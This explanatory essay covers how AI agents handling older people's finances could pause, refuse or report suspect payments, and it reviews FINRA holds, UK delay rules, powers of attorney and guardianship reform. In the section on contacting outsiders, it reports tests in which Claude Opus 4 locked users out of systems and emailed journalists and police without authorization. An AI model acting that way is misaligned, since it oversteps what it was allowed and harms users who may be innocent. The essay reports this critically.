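While she is well, the principal could list payments that should continue whatever her state, such as rent, utilities, insurance and prescriptions. Each should have a fixed payee and a ceiling. Her son, for example, should not be able to add himself as a "carer" at $800 a week. The list also needs a review date, perhaps 90 days after anyone last heard from her, or the AI agent might keep paying to heat a house she has left for good. On that date the agent should ask a person to review the list and keep paying until someone answers, because stopping automatically would only delay the power cut that the list is meant to prevent.

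## Pausing, refusing and reporting suspect instructions

An AI agent that doubts a payment instruction has options besides paying or refusing. It can ask the 78-year-old what the $4,000 is for, call her landline, or wait two days. The table lists the main responses roughly in order of how much they intrude on her.

| Response | Helps most with | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the payment and ask again | Lost capacity, or a false story she has believed | A thief or a coercer answers for her |
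| Confirm privately | Impersonation, and sometimes coercion | The call reveals the suspicion to someone beside her |
| Delay | Impersonation, passing confusion, and coercion by someone who must leave | She misses a deadline, or a coercer at home gets angry |
| Lower her limits | Repeated losses from any of the three failures | She can't pay a large genuine bill |
| Require a second approver | Impersonation and lost capacity | The approver vetoes a competent choice, or is the abuser |
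| Consult a trusted contact | Lost capacity, and coercion by somebody else | The contact is the abuser, or tells the abuser |
| Refuse | Any of the three, if the evidence is strong | A mistake overrules her |
| Report to the authorities | Coercion, and exploitation of someone who can't protect herself | She faces an investigation she didn't want, or retaliation |

The order would differ for some people. A woman who keeps her finances from her family might rather wait two weeks than have the AI agent call her nephew. The agent also doesn't have to start with the mildest step. If someone reset her password an hour ago, asking again on the same phone would only reach the thief, so the agent should call the number she registered before the reset.

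Asking the principal again works best when the agent gives her something new to check, such as an account number that differs from the one on her roofer's last invoice.

Lower limits should end on a fixed date unless she renews them. Otherwise a precaution after one odd payment could permanently reduce her control of her money, without the hearing a court would hold before appointing a guardian.

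An AI agent's refusal stops only its own actions. The 78-year-old can still visit her bank and send the $4,000, so the decision is still hers. But if she is housebound and relies on the agent for all her banking, its refusal may in practice be final, so it should at least help her reach a person at the bank.

### How long a US brokerage can hold money

Brokerage firms already have written rules for several of these steps. Rule 2165 of FINRA, which regulates them in the United States, lets a firm hold a transaction or withdrawal if it reasonably believes that someone is financially exploiting a "specified adult". The term covers everyone aged 65 or over, and younger adults who the firm reasonably believes cannot protect their own interests because of an impairment. The rule is a safe harbour, so it protects firms that place a hold but does not require them to do so.

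Suppose the 78-year-old asks her broker to sell her $60,000 bond fund and send the money to a man she has met online. The firm can hold the payment for 15 business days. Within two business days it must explain the hold to everyone who has authority over the account and to her trusted contact, if she has one. It can add 10 business days if an internal review supports its belief, and another 30 if it has also reported the matter to a state agency, a regulator or a court, for a total of 55 business days, or 11 weeks. A state agency can prolong the hold by asking. Meanwhile the firm must let her ordinary bill payments through, because the safe harbour doesn't cover holds on payments the firm has no reason to suspect.

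Because of the age limit, firms don't have to judge anyone's mental abilities. But a sharp 66-year-old can also lose access to her money for 11 weeks on a suspicion that would not justify a hold on a 64-year-old's money under the same rule. The rule also doesn't cover lost capacity by itself, so if the 78-year-old no longer understood the bond sale but nobody was exploiting her, the firm could not use Rule 2165 to place a hold.

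In August 2026, FINRA (2026) asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to approve raising the maximum hold under Rule 2165 to 145 business days. It also proposed a new Rule 2166, which would let firms delay a payment by any customer for up to 10 business days if they reasonably believed that fraud was involved, including identity theft and account takeover. In November, FINRA's published answers about its rules still gave 55 days as the maximum under Rule 2165.

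The short delay is the better of the two proposals. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), which proposed five days instead of 10, describes the delay as a way to give the firm time to reach the customer away from the fraudster and persuade them not to go ahead. Fraudsters often rely on urgency. A conversation about that particular kind of scam may be enough to free the customer from the fraudster's influence, and the customer still makes the decision.

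The longer holds are harder to defend. A firm can extend one beyond 55 days only if it has followed up with the authority, has received no response and still believes that exploitation is taking place. A competent woman could therefore be kept from her money for another 18 weeks because an overworked agency didn't answer an email. InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026) quotes Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, who objects to "months-long freezes" for investors who have done everything right. FINRA responds that, according to protective-services workers, investigations of financial exploitation can take over a year.

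In FINRA's 2020 survey of its member firms, about 53% of respondents had been unable to resolve a matter within 25 business days. Of those with slower matters, about 59% said these took 51 to 100 business days on average. But FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 20-34* (2020) lists only 238 respondents, compared with 3,519 member firms, and firms that had struggled with a hold had more reason to reply. The figures also don't show how much money the holds saved or how many customers were making a free choice.

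The regulator, FINRA, acknowledges that holds may cause customers to miss investments or time-sensitive payments, and that some people will see them as an imposition on their autonomy, but says it cannot estimate how large these harms are.

PIABA (2026), the professional association of lawyers who represent investors, argues that FINRA should make firms' duty to delay suspicious payments explicit. It notes that most states already require brokers to report suspected exploitation of older people. A duty would stop firms from ignoring obvious fraud, but a firm penalized only for the fraud it missed would delay too many payments.

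### The mutual fund bill

Congress has passed a bill that would give mutual funds a similar power. The House approved it by 414 votes to 2 in June and the Senate unanimously on 18 November, leaving only the president's signature (Almazora, 2026, *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions*).

The U.S. Congress' *Financial Exploitation Prevention Act of 2025* would apply to accounts that customers hold directly with a fund, if the fund opted in. It defines a specified adult as FINRA does. A fund could hold the proceeds of a sale for 15 business days, and then another 10 while it reviewed the facts. During the extension, the money would have to be kept in a demand deposit account, from which the fund could release it at once. A state regulator, an agency or a court could extend the hold.

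Neither the bill nor FINRA's rules give this protection to the provider of an AI agent. The provider's right to delay a payment would have to come from its contract with the principal. FINRA notes that some brokerage firms already rely on their account agreements to place holds. A provider could do the same, as long as the principal chooses while she is well how long a hold lasts and which payments it covers.

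### Four days for a British bank

Since 30 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have also had more time to examine suspicious payments. FIN's *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) explains that a bank can delay a payment if, by the end of the day after the order, it has reasonable grounds to suspect a third party of fraud or dishonesty. The delay can last up to three more days, but no longer than the bank needs to decide whether to send the money. If the 78-year-old orders a payment on Monday, the bank must have its grounds by the end of Tuesday and can then wait until the end of Friday.

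This rule suits scams in which someone tricks the customer into paying. It may not cover a son who openly threatens his mother, because a court might not call that coercion fraud or dishonesty. It does not cover a confused woman whom nobody is deceiving.

The Tuesday deadline is also short, and an AI agent could help the bank meet it. If the agent has read an email announcing the roofer's "new account details", and the principal has agreed to let it warn the bank, the agent can say that the account number changed this morning, without forwarding the rest of her email.

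The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates these firms, and its *GC24/5* makes clear that the law does not oblige them to delay payments. But they have a financial reason to do so, because since 7 October 2024 payment firms have been required to reimburse victims of this type of fraud. The FCA's *FG24/6* presents the extra time as support for that requirement. A bank that may have to repay $4,000 will readily accept a delay that mostly burdens its customer.

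### When the trusted contact is the abuser

FINRA's Rule 4512 requires brokerage firms to make reasonable efforts to obtain the name of a trusted contact for each ordinary customer's account. A firm can meet this requirement by asking on a form, and customers can decline to name anyone. The firm can contact this person about possible exploitation, the customer's health or whereabouts, or who holds a power of attorney. The contact gets no power to trade or withdraw money.

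In FINRA's 2024 investor survey, 42% of respondents said they had named a trusted contact. Of those who hadn't, 81% didn't recall anyone asking them to, and 49% were willing to name one. Many more people would probably have one if firms asked more clearly. FINRA also wants to let firms use the more familiar term "emergency contact", and to let customers name one person for all their accounts at once.

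The rule lets a customer name any adult as a trusted contact, including someone who already holds a power of attorney. The 78-year-old's son might be her attorney-in-fact, her trusted contact and the person taking her money. FINRA doesn't require a firm to tell people about a hold if it reasonably suspects them, and the mutual fund bill has a similar exception. These exceptions help only if the firm suspects the right person. If it thinks an online stranger is behind the payments, it will tell the son its concerns, and he can then invent a more convincing explanation.

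An AI agent can reduce this risk by asking the principal for two contacts who don't live together and who have no authority over her money. When it consults one of them, it should begin with a question that reveals little, such as whether they have spoken to her this week. A contact who has seen her recently may know that she is replacing her roof, and the agent can learn this without mentioning the $4,000 or her memory. Even an honest contact might repeat the question to her son, though, so a principal who fears him should be able to decline to name any contacts.

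### Refusing a son's power of attorney

A bank faces a harder decision when the suspicious instruction comes from someone with a valid power of attorney. Section 119 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act protects a bank that accepts a power of attorney in good faith, and section 120 penalises a bank that refuses a notarised one without a good reason.

Utah Code's *Liability for refusal to accept acknowledged power of attorney* is the state's version of section 120. The bank has seven business days to accept the document or ask for more, such as a certification or a lawyer's opinion. It must then accept within five business days of receiving what it asked for. If it wrongly refuses, a court can order it to accept the power and pay the other side's legal costs.

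The statute lists several grounds for refusal, including a good-faith belief that the power is invalid or doesn't cover the transaction. That ground won't always help the 78-year-old, because her son's power may be valid and broad enough to cover a $60,000 transfer. The bank can still refuse if it tells the state's adult protective agency it believes in good faith that he may be exploiting her, or if it knows someone else has made such a report. It doesn't have to prove the abuse or wait for the agency to investigate.

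This is a sensible way to stop a theft in progress, but it requires the bank to make an accusation in order to refuse. An employee who only wants to ask the mother a few questions must either settle for the seven days or report her son. If the report is mistaken and the bank rejects everything he presents, her care home may go unpaid while the agency investigates. The bank could avoid this by refusing the $60,000 transfer and continuing to honour his payments to the care home.

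The provider of an AI agent might be in the bank's position if the son presented the same document and asked to take over her account. The statute applies to companies, but it excuses any that would not have had to deal with the principal herself in the same circumstances. A provider should therefore have staff who can review a power of attorney within a week, because an AI agent can't establish whether the son is honest by asking him.

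### Whether intervention saves money

The best-known evidence that intervention works comes from bank staff. AARP, the American organisation for older people, offers them a training course called BankSafe. In an evaluation by Virginia Tech, staff who took it reported about four times as many suspected cases as untrained staff and saved about 16 times as much money.

The large difference is encouraging, but the number of reports is a weak measure of success, because training people to look for exploitation will produce more reports even if some are wrong. The amount of money saved leaves out customers whose genuine payments arrived late, and a single blocked transfer of $100,000 can greatly change a ratio of money saved. Bank staff can also talk to the customer face to face, so the result may not apply to a message on a phone.

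Staff confidence is even weaker evidence. *Financial Exploitation of Older Clients* (Cerino, Miller and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 30 financial professionals. Most felt well prepared to support a client who was being exploited, but the survey did not test whether they could recognise exploitation.

A provider could produce much better evidence by running a trial with principals who agreed to take part. It could randomly assign their borderline payments to a private call, a two-day hold or both, and follow up a month later. It would need to count the losses it prevented, the genuine payments it delayed, and the people who stopped using the AI agent because of these checks.

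### When a hold is worth its cost

Until such figures exist, a designer can at least make the trade-off explicit. Let *p* be the chance that an instruction is compromised, which here means that coercion, impersonation or lost capacity lies behind it. Let *L* be the loss if it goes through, *r* the share of that loss a hold would prevent, and *c* the cost of delaying a genuine instruction. The AI agent should hold the payment when

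*p* × *r* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

The left side is the expected loss that a hold would prevent, and the right side is the expected cost of delaying someone who meant what she asked for. Suppose *p* is 5%, *r* is 0.5 and *c* is $20. For the $4,000 transfer, the left side is $100 and the right side is $19, so the AI agent should hold the transfer. For a $60 grocery order, the left side is $1.50 and the right side is still $19, so the agent should proceed. The two sides are equal when the transaction is $760.

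The 5% applies when something already looks wrong, such as a new payee. If only one in 1,000 ordinary $4,000 instructions is compromised, holding each one would prevent an average loss of $2 at a cost of nearly $20. With the same *r* and *c*, holding a $4,000 payment is worthwhile only if *p* is above about 1%. The AI agent therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of *p*, but it needs a reason for suspicion to hold a payment, unless the principal has chosen a delay for all large payments.

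The cost of waiting matters just as much. If a hold would make her lose the roofer, and so $200, the right side rises to $190 and the AI agent should not hold the money. It can still ask her about the payment, since asking does almost no harm. It should also check for any deadline before it decides.

A single value of *r* doesn't show how the three failures differ. The figures in the next table are invented, and together they give the same 5% chance and the same 50% effectiveness for a two-day hold.

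| Failure | Chance | Share of cases a private call would stop | Share of cases a two-day hold would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 2% | 90% | 80% |
| Lost capacity | 2% | 10% | 25% |
| Coercion | 1% | 10% | 40% |

On these figures, a call would prevent an expected $84 of losses on the $4,000 transfer, almost as much as the hold, and would cost her perhaps $2 in annoyance. The AI agent should therefore call first. If she confirms the payment, the chance that something is wrong falls to about 3%, mostly from lost capacity or coercion. A hold would still be worthwhile then, because it would prevent about $40 of expected losses at a cost of about $19.

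For a $1,500 payment, the call changes the decision. Before the call, holding the payment would cost $19 and prevent an expected loss of $37.50. After the call, a hold would prevent an expected loss of only about $15, so the AI agent should pay.

### What the calculation leaves out

The $20 accounts for inconvenience but leaves out the loss of dignity. A woman who has managed a household for 50 years may resent having to explain a church donation, even if the money arrives only two days late. She may start to ask permission for things that are hers to decide. A designer could raise *c* to account for this, but nobody has a good way to put a dollar value on it, and a provider would be tempted to set that value at zero.

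A hold can also provoke violence. In the table, the chance of coercion is 1%. Suppose one coercer in ten would injure her because of a hold, and she would pay $100,000 to avoid the injury. The expected harm is then $100, which cancels the entire benefit of holding the $4,000. The figures are crude, but they show why a threatened woman's own judgment about a hold should count for more than the formula.

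The rule treats each payment separately, but mistakes often fall on the same people. If a tremor makes a woman's typing look unfamiliar, an AI agent may put *p* at 5% for every large payment she makes. If she makes 40 such payments a year, it could wrongly hold all of them, at a cost of $800 and much frustration, while a younger neighbour has none delayed. The average result across all users could still look excellent. Providers should therefore publish how often they delay genuine payments by older and disabled people, and lower their estimate of *p* for anyone whose held payments repeatedly prove genuine.

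Finally, whoever applies the rule may not bear both *L* and *c*. A bank that must reimburse fraud bears *L* while its customer bears *c*, so the bank is inclined to delay too many instructions. A provider that isn't liable for fraud but fears losing subscribers is inclined to delay too few. The UK rule partly corrects the bank's bias by making banks liable for interest and charges that a delay causes the customer. A provider could go further and pay the customer a fixed $20 whenever it delays a genuine instruction, which would give it a reason to consider *c* each time.

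### Whether an AI agent should contact outsiders

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI began to introduce a trusted contact feature in ChatGPT, meant for concerns about self-harm rather than money (IT Brief UK, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults*, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* explains that an adult user can name one other adult, who must accept within a week. If automated monitoring detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that raises a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that the company may notify the contact and encourages the user to reach out to them.

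A trained team then reviews the case, and OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour, according to heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*. If the reviewers find an acute risk, the contact gets a general notice that includes none of the conversation. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

Several of these features would suit a financial version. Requiring the contact to accept the role ensures that they know about it, whereas under FINRA's rule firms need only ask the customer for a name and contact details. Human review catches some false alarms before they reach the family. Keeping the notice brief protects the user's privacy.

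Warning the user first is considerate in a mental health crisis, but this would need to change because it could alert a thief or a coercive son. The rules for removing the contact would also need to change. Much as with the nephew who receives copies of her log, removal should trigger an immediate notice and, for large payments only, take effect after a few days.

Developers have disagreed more about whether an AI system should contact outsiders the user has not chosen, such as the police. In May 2025 Anthropic reported tests that gave its model Claude Opus 4 command-line access, instructions to act boldly and evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. The model sometimes locked users out of systems and emailed journalists and law enforcement. Many people objected that they could not trust an assistant that might report them because of a misunderstanding.

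In January 2026, Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a statement of the behaviour the company wants from the model, asked Claude to basically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization, at least for now. Anthropic reasoned that the model's judgment was not yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society had not prepared for such reports. Claude can still object or refuse to take part.

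The case for reporting is strongest when the principal is isolated. If a woman's son controls her phone, post and visitors, her AI agent may be the only witness. Most US states already require brokers to report suspected exploitation, and it seems odd to hold an AI agent to a lower standard when it sees far more than a broker does.

But an AI agent has only the information that reaches it, and others can exploit this. A jealous sister could send emails that make an honest brother look like a thief, and an agent that reported every suspicion would report him. It would also make the same mistake in thousands of homes. Reporting every alarm from the detector that wrongly flagged 485 competent people among 10,000 users would send investigators to all 485. A woman who fears being investigated may stop confiding in the agent, even about a son who frightens her.

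It is better for the AI agent to bring strong evidence to a trained person at the provider, who can try to reach the principal safely and decide whether to report. That person can answer an investigator's questions and is responsible for the decision. The principal should know from the start that this can happen and what kind of evidence would lead to it. If she asks for help herself, no review is necessary, and an AI agent that can make phone calls should call the police when she tells it to.

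## Who directs the AI agent when the principal cannot

A two-day hold gives the 78-year-old's AI agent time to check a payment, but doesn't help if she can no longer understand her investments. Someone else then has to make decisions about them. If she signed a durable power of attorney, that person is the attorney-in-fact she chose. If she didn't, a court may appoint a guardian. Guardianship has a long record of taking too much control from people and rarely giving it back, and badly designed software could easily do the same.

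### Why guardianship needed reform

Under a traditional full guardianship, a woman who couldn't manage a share portfolio might also lose the right to choose her home, hire a lawyer or marry. In 1987 the Associated Press examined about 2,200 guardianship files from across the United States and found that courts often appointed guardians on little evidence and failed to supervise them. Representative Claude Pepper, who took up the findings in Congress, said a typical person under guardianship had fewer rights than a typical convicted felon.

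April Parks, a professional guardian in Nevada, took control of older people's homes and savings with a court's approval. In 2019, a judge sentenced her to at least 16 years in prison for exploiting those people. *Pathways to and Consequences of Surrogate Decision-Making for Older Adults* (Teaster, Bolkan and Meyers, 2020) still described the oversight of people who decide for others as inadequate.

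Guardianships also seldom end before the person dies. A woman who has recovered from a stroke must persuade the court that took away her rights to restore them, and she may have to pay her lawyer with money her guardian controls. A 2017 study for the American Bar Association by Erica Wood, Pamela Teaster and Jenica Cassidy found little data on how often courts restore people's rights. Without better records, nobody can tell how many people recover but can't get out of guardianship.

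### Smaller orders and a way back

The Uniform Law Commission (2017), which drafted the Uniform Power of Attorney Act under an earlier name, responded with the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act. This is the third revision of a 1969 model law. By the commission's count, nineteen states have adopted some version of that model law.

Under the 2017 act, a court may not appoint a guardian if something less restrictive would meet the person's needs. One alternative is a "protective arrangement", an order that deals with a single problem. The Kansas Judicial Council's examples are admission to a nursing home and the sale of a house. A judge could approve the sale of the 78-year-old's house and leave her in charge of everything else. If she needs continuing help, the judge can give a guardian some powers and leave her the rest. A judge who orders a full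 guardianship has to explain why a limited one would not be enough.

Kohn and English (2022) point out that most courts had long been able to make limited orders but did so only sporadically. They argue that a law must make limited orders the easier choice, not just state a preference for them. The 2017 act tries to do this partly through its forms, including a model order that, according to the National Center on Elder Abuse, makes a limited order easier to request and write. Software designers face the same problem. If the screen for handing over an AI agent has one large button marked "transfer control", most families will press it, however many narrower options are in a menu behind it.

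The act also makes a guardianship easier to end. Once someone presents initial evidence that it should end, the court must end it unless someone proves that the person still needs it. Where the act requires the court to appoint a lawyer for the person, that lawyer must argue for what the person wants, as far as the lawyer can find out (National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel, *New uniform law expands protections in adult guardianship proceedings*, 2017). If the lawyer argued for what seemed best for the person instead, nobody in court might present the person's own view.

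### Deciding with support

In supported decision-making, the person still makes her own decisions, and she chooses supporters who help her gather information, compare her options and tell others what she has decided. The 78-year-old's niece might explain to her that selling the bond fund would end her $250 a month, but the niece couldn't sell the fund. Texas became the first US state to recognise such agreements by statute in 2015. In 2017 the American Bar Association urged legislatures to have supported decision-making fully considered before guardianship, according to the Center for Public Representation's *SDM Resource Library*.

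The strongest legal basis for this idea is Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006). Under it, people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and governments must give them access to the support they need to use it. Any measure that affects their legal capacity must respect their "will and preferences", guard against undue influence, last for the shortest time possible and be regularly reviewed by an independent body.

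Countries disagree about whether Article 12 ever allows one person to decide for another. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that it does not, and that governments must abolish substitute decision-making. If nobody can find out what a person wants despite serious efforts, the committee said others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than on what they think is good for her. One argument for abolition is that a person's family and doctors have less reason to do the harder work of helping her decide if a court can replace her decision.

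Melvyn Freeman and colleagues replied in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that abolition could deprive people with severe mental illness of treatment and so damage their other rights. Australia and Canada ratified the convention but declared that they read Article 12 as permitting substitute decisions in some circumstances. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

For a woman in a coma, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Somebody will decide for her whatever the law calls it, and under the 2017 act a guardian must also start from what she would have chosen. The case is harder when a woman clearly says she wants to send $20,000 to her brother, but he died in 1998 and a man on the phone is pretending to be him. Stopping the payment overrides what she says, but it arguably serves her wish to help her brother. It would be cruel to forbid anyone to stop it,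 though the power to stop one payment doesn't have to include the power to choose where she lives.

There is little evidence on whether supported decision-making or guardianship leaves people better off. Nina Kohn, Jeremy Blumenthal and Amy Campbell reviewed supported decision-making in 2013 and found too little research to tell whether it achieved its aims or whether supporters were steering the people they helped. Pilots since then have mostly been small. A pilot whose participants already have supporters they trust is weak evidence of how the approach would work for a woman whose only supporter is a son she fears. The evidence for guardianship is no better. Courts don't appoint guardians at random, so people with guardians already differed from people without them before the appointment, which makes their outcomes hard to compare.

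Recent reforms have moved both away from guardianship and toward it. Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act, which came into force in 2023, replaced a wardship system dating from 1871 and originally gave the courts until April 2026 to review every adult ward. In the United States, the American Bar Association has amended Model Rule 1.14, its ethics rule on clients with diminished capacity. The Center for Public Representation calls the amendment groundbreaking, but condemns a Department of Veterans Affairs initiative that it says targets veterans for guardianship.

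### Handing over one task at a time

The Irish act has three main levels of help. An assistant explains things, a co-decision-maker decides jointly with the person, and a court-appointed representative decides particular matters for them. An AI agent could use similar levels, set separately for each task. Here is how that might look if the 78-year-old has had a stroke and her daughter holds her power of attorney.

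| Task | Who decides | What the AI agent does for the principal | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries up to $120 | The principal | Reads out the order and the price | None needed |
| Existing utility bills | The principal, who approved them in advance | Pays them and tells her | Six months |
| New payees | The principal and her daughter together | Explains the payment to each of them | Three months |
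| Sale of investments | Her daughter | Tells her before each sale and passes on any objection | Three months |
| Gifts | The principal, with a private call above $200 | Compares the gift with wishes she recorded earlier | Three months |

Access to information should be just as narrow. The daughter needs the bond fund statements but not her mother's messages to a friend.

The principal should hear about decisions even when she can't make them. If her daughter plans to sell the bond fund, the AI agent can explain the plan to the principal in two sentences and ask what she thinks. Her objection might not stop the sale, but the agent should pass it on in her own words. For a large sale, the agent should also send the objection to someone who has nothing to gain from the sale, because the principal may be objecting to her daughter.

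The review dates matter most for restoring the principal's powers. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who lose control of their investments after a stroke, 40 recover within six months. If they have to apply to regain control and only half do, the other 20 stay restricted unnecessarily. If control instead returns automatically unless an independent reviewer finds that the person still needs the restriction, and reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, four recovered people stay restricted and six people regain control that they can't use safely.

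These figures are invented, and the two kinds of mistake are not equally serious, since one of those six people could lose their life savings in an afternoon. The mother could therefore regain control over her investments in stages, beginning with sales up to $2,000. But whoever wants to keep a restriction should have to renew it. If the daughter forgets the review, joint approval could replace her sole control, so that her mother regains some say without having to ask.

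### Powers that wait for incapacity

A principal who plans ahead can avoid most of this litigation, but she has to choose when the other person's power begins. Under NCCUSL's Uniform Power of Attorney Act, it begins when she signs, unless the document sets a later date or event. A "springing" power begins later, usually when she loses capacity.

Springing powers appeal to people who don't want to give up control while they are well. The Law Reform Commission of British Columbia recommended them in *Enduring Power of Attorney* because many principals were uncomfortable with a power that took effect at once. A woman who signs an immediate power at 70 and loses capacity at 82 gives her son 12 extra years to misuse it, although for most of that time she could notice the misuse and revoke the power.

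But somebody has to establish that she has lost capacity, and then convince the bank. UT CLE, which trains lawyers in Texas, reports that many estate planners advise against springing powers because this process can be slow and delay bill payments. Planners also commonly argue that if she doesn't trust her son with the power now, she shouldn't trust him when she can no longer watch him.

In a Kentucky case, a power of attorney never took effect. Linda Miller signed it in 2015, and it was to become "effective only upon my disability as confirmed by my personal physician in writing". On 6 December 2017 her lawyer used it to create a trust that named Marcy Doolin as beneficiary. The next day, a court entered a judgment that Miller was disabled. She died in 2022, and Doolin asked the courts to uphold the trust.

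In *Marcy Doolin v. David L. Owen* (2025), the Kentucky Court of Appeals ruled that the trust had been void from the start. The power of attorney required Miller's personal physician, Dr Francis Weinstock, to confirm the disability in writing, and nobody could produce a confirmation from before the lawyer created the trust. Doolin offered a brain scan and another doctor's report. The trial court accepted that they supported a finding that Miller was disabled at the time, but they could not replace Weinstock's written confirmation. Miller had apparently also signed a power of attorney without this condition in 2016, but the lawyer had relied on the one from 2015.

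Greenleaf Trust's *Agents Amending Trusts* (2026) treats the case as a warning against conditions that only one named doctor can satisfy. That is good advice, but the ruling was also defensible. Miller had chosen a condition to limit her attorney-in-fact's power, and he made a major change to her affairs without meeting it. If courts waived such conditions whenever the principal turned out to be incapacitated, the conditions would protect nobody.

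Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, if the person the principal named to certify her incapacity is "unable or unwilling" to do so, a physician can do it in writing instead (text on FindLaw). This covers a doctor who has retired or refuses to sign, but it might not cover one who was never asked.

The State Bar of Michigan's *Letter of Understanding* describes a middle course, in which the principal signs a power of attorney and gives it to a third person to keep. That person hands it to the attorney-in-fact once they judge that the principal can't manage her affairs, after talking to her doctors and family if necessary. This is quicker than waiting for a certificate, but it depends heavily on one person's judgment.

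An AI agent could hold back a permission in much the same way. The principal should name at least two people who can confirm that she has lost capacity, say what kind of record counts, and ask them now whether they are willing to provide it. She could also set a separate rule for urgent bills. If a hospital confirms that she is a patient, her daughter might be able to pay existing bills of up to $1,500 a month for 60 days without a finding that she has lost capacity.

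### When the AI agent's help is no longer enough

An AI agent may also delay the need for someone else to take over. It can remind the principal that a tax payment is due, explain the form and check her arithmetic. In *When AI Can No Longer Help*, a talk at Carnegie Mellon University, London (2024) used the term "agency transfer point" for the moment when such help is no longer enough for a particular task. Responsibility for that task then has to pass to another person.

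London, Chang and colleagues (2026) observe that people have paid little attention to what happens after AI support lets someone avoid an agency transfer point. If her abilities continue to decline, she will reach that point again. The 78-year-old might have needed help with her taxes at 79 without an AI agent, but might manage until 83 with one. By then she may be living alone with much more severe memory loss, and the sister who would have helped her at 79 may have died. Her family may have had no practice helping her, because the AI agent had made everything look fine.

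The change can be temporary or partial. In their cooking study, Yaddaden and colleagues call the moments when light prompting no longer keeps someone safe or on task "transition points", and they recommend firmer help only at those moments. Similarly, an AI agent's principal might need her daughter to complete one tax return after an illness, but not the next.

London and colleagues consider whether people should have to make a contingency plan before using such a system. In the 2024 talk, the plan was an advance directive naming who should take over. The argument for requiring one is that an AI agent creates a dependence that could end abruptly, and the best time to prepare is before the person's abilities decline. Setting up an assistant takes planning and memory, the abilities it is meant to make up for, as London, Razin and colleagues point out in *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially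 Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults*, and writing a contingency plan takes them too.

A strict requirement to name someone would exclude people who have nobody to name. They may need an AI agent more than anyone, and without it they might reach the transfer point years earlier. A requirement could also give a controlling son more power, since his mother would have to name someone to keep the service and he may be the only person she sees. The person she names may also decline cognitively. In a study of ten older adults and their informal carers, five of the carers said they sometimes experienced cognitive decline beyond normal ageing.

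It would be better to require the provider to ask each principal who should take over which task, and to accept "nobody" as an answer. If a principal names nobody, the provider would need its own plan, such as continuing essential payments while a trained employee contacts local services. Once a year, the provider should also ask anyone a principal has named whether they are still willing and able to take over. The AI agent could help a principal make her plan by asking about concrete situations, which London and colleagues also discuss. But it shouldn't be the one to suggest that she can manage without a human successor, because its provider earns money for as long as she keeps the subscription.

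### Whom the AI agent should work for

If the daughter takes over the investments, the AI agent might seem to have a new principal. For *Dynamic Agent Affiliation* (2024), Mai Lee Chang and colleagues asked older people what they would want, using storyboards, which are short illustrated stories about technology that doesn't exist yet. In one, an AI agent goes with an older woman to an appointment, and her son later asks it about the visit. According to Chang's summary of the study, the participants were 18 healthy older adults, 10 in the early stages of cognitive decline, and the carers of those 10.

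Healthy participants pictured the AI agent working for them at first. Both they and participants in decline expected its loyalty to shift gradually towards the carers as decline progressed. Healthy participants wanted it to decide as they would, while those in decline preferred it to decide as their carers would, partly because they worried about being a burden. People without children imagined a closer relationship with the AI agent and were more willing to give it control.

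Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, interviewed 16 healthy older adults and nine pairs, each a person with memory problems and a carer. Healthy participants wanted an AI agent that stayed in the background and did what they told it, while those with memory problems wanted it to speak up for them once they no longer could. One 70-year-old woman wanted her legal papers to give it a formal role. The carers mostly wanted the final say themselves.

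Opinions on what the AI agent should tell carers were just as mixed. A man of 69 said that if he often made mistakes with his spending, "my children need to know." A woman of 71 feared that her children would ask the AI agent about her driving and that it would "rat you out". Another participant described a friend with memory problems whose son and lawyer had changed her will without consulting her. The friend was afraid to look for a new lawyer in case her son stopped loving her. The participant thought an AI agent could raise the matter without the son blaming his mother. However, a son who knows that his mother controls the AI agent may well blame her anyway.

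Participants were reacting to stories, not products, and their reactions depended on wording. In trial runs, people with memory problems disliked the terms "AI" and "agents" but were more open to the same stories about a "bot". Participants with memory problems also answered with their carers present, so some may have been reluctant to say they wanted to keep things from their carers.

Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found many such secrets. They interviewed ten older adults who reported cognitive decline, each with an informal carer, three times over about three weeks. Only one carer was the older person's adult child. Half were friends or neighbours, which may have made it easier to talk about what the children didn't know. An 86-year-old woman who used a power wheelchair relied on neighbours to help her dress. She left her front door unlocked so that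 they could get in, and hid this from her son, who was already annoyed that she didn't ask him for help more often.

The interviewers deliberately didn't ask about AI agents, but the case is a good test for one. An agent that worked for her son would tell him about the door, and she might lose the arrangement that kept her at home. An agent that kept quiet would leave her at risk from anyone who tried the handle. The agent could instead suggest a keypad lock to her and offer to send the code to the neighbours she chose. Lee and colleagues propose something similar for early decline, when the agent would give a nearby friend only the detail needed for a task. Later, it might send distant relatives a brief summary.

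Participants' expectation that loyalty will shift towards carers is therefore a poor basis for a default setting, because it combines who gives the instructions with whose interests the AI agent serves, and a designer can keep these apart. A guardian gives instructions but has to use that power for the person under guardianship. The same should hold for anyone who directs an AI agent on its principal's behalf. The daughter may direct the sale of the bond fund, but if she tells the AI agent to move the proceeds into her own account, it should treat that as a possible misuse of her power. London, Razin and colleagues similarly argue that such a system should act as a fiduciary of its user, with a duty to put the user's interests first, because of the amount of private information it would hold.

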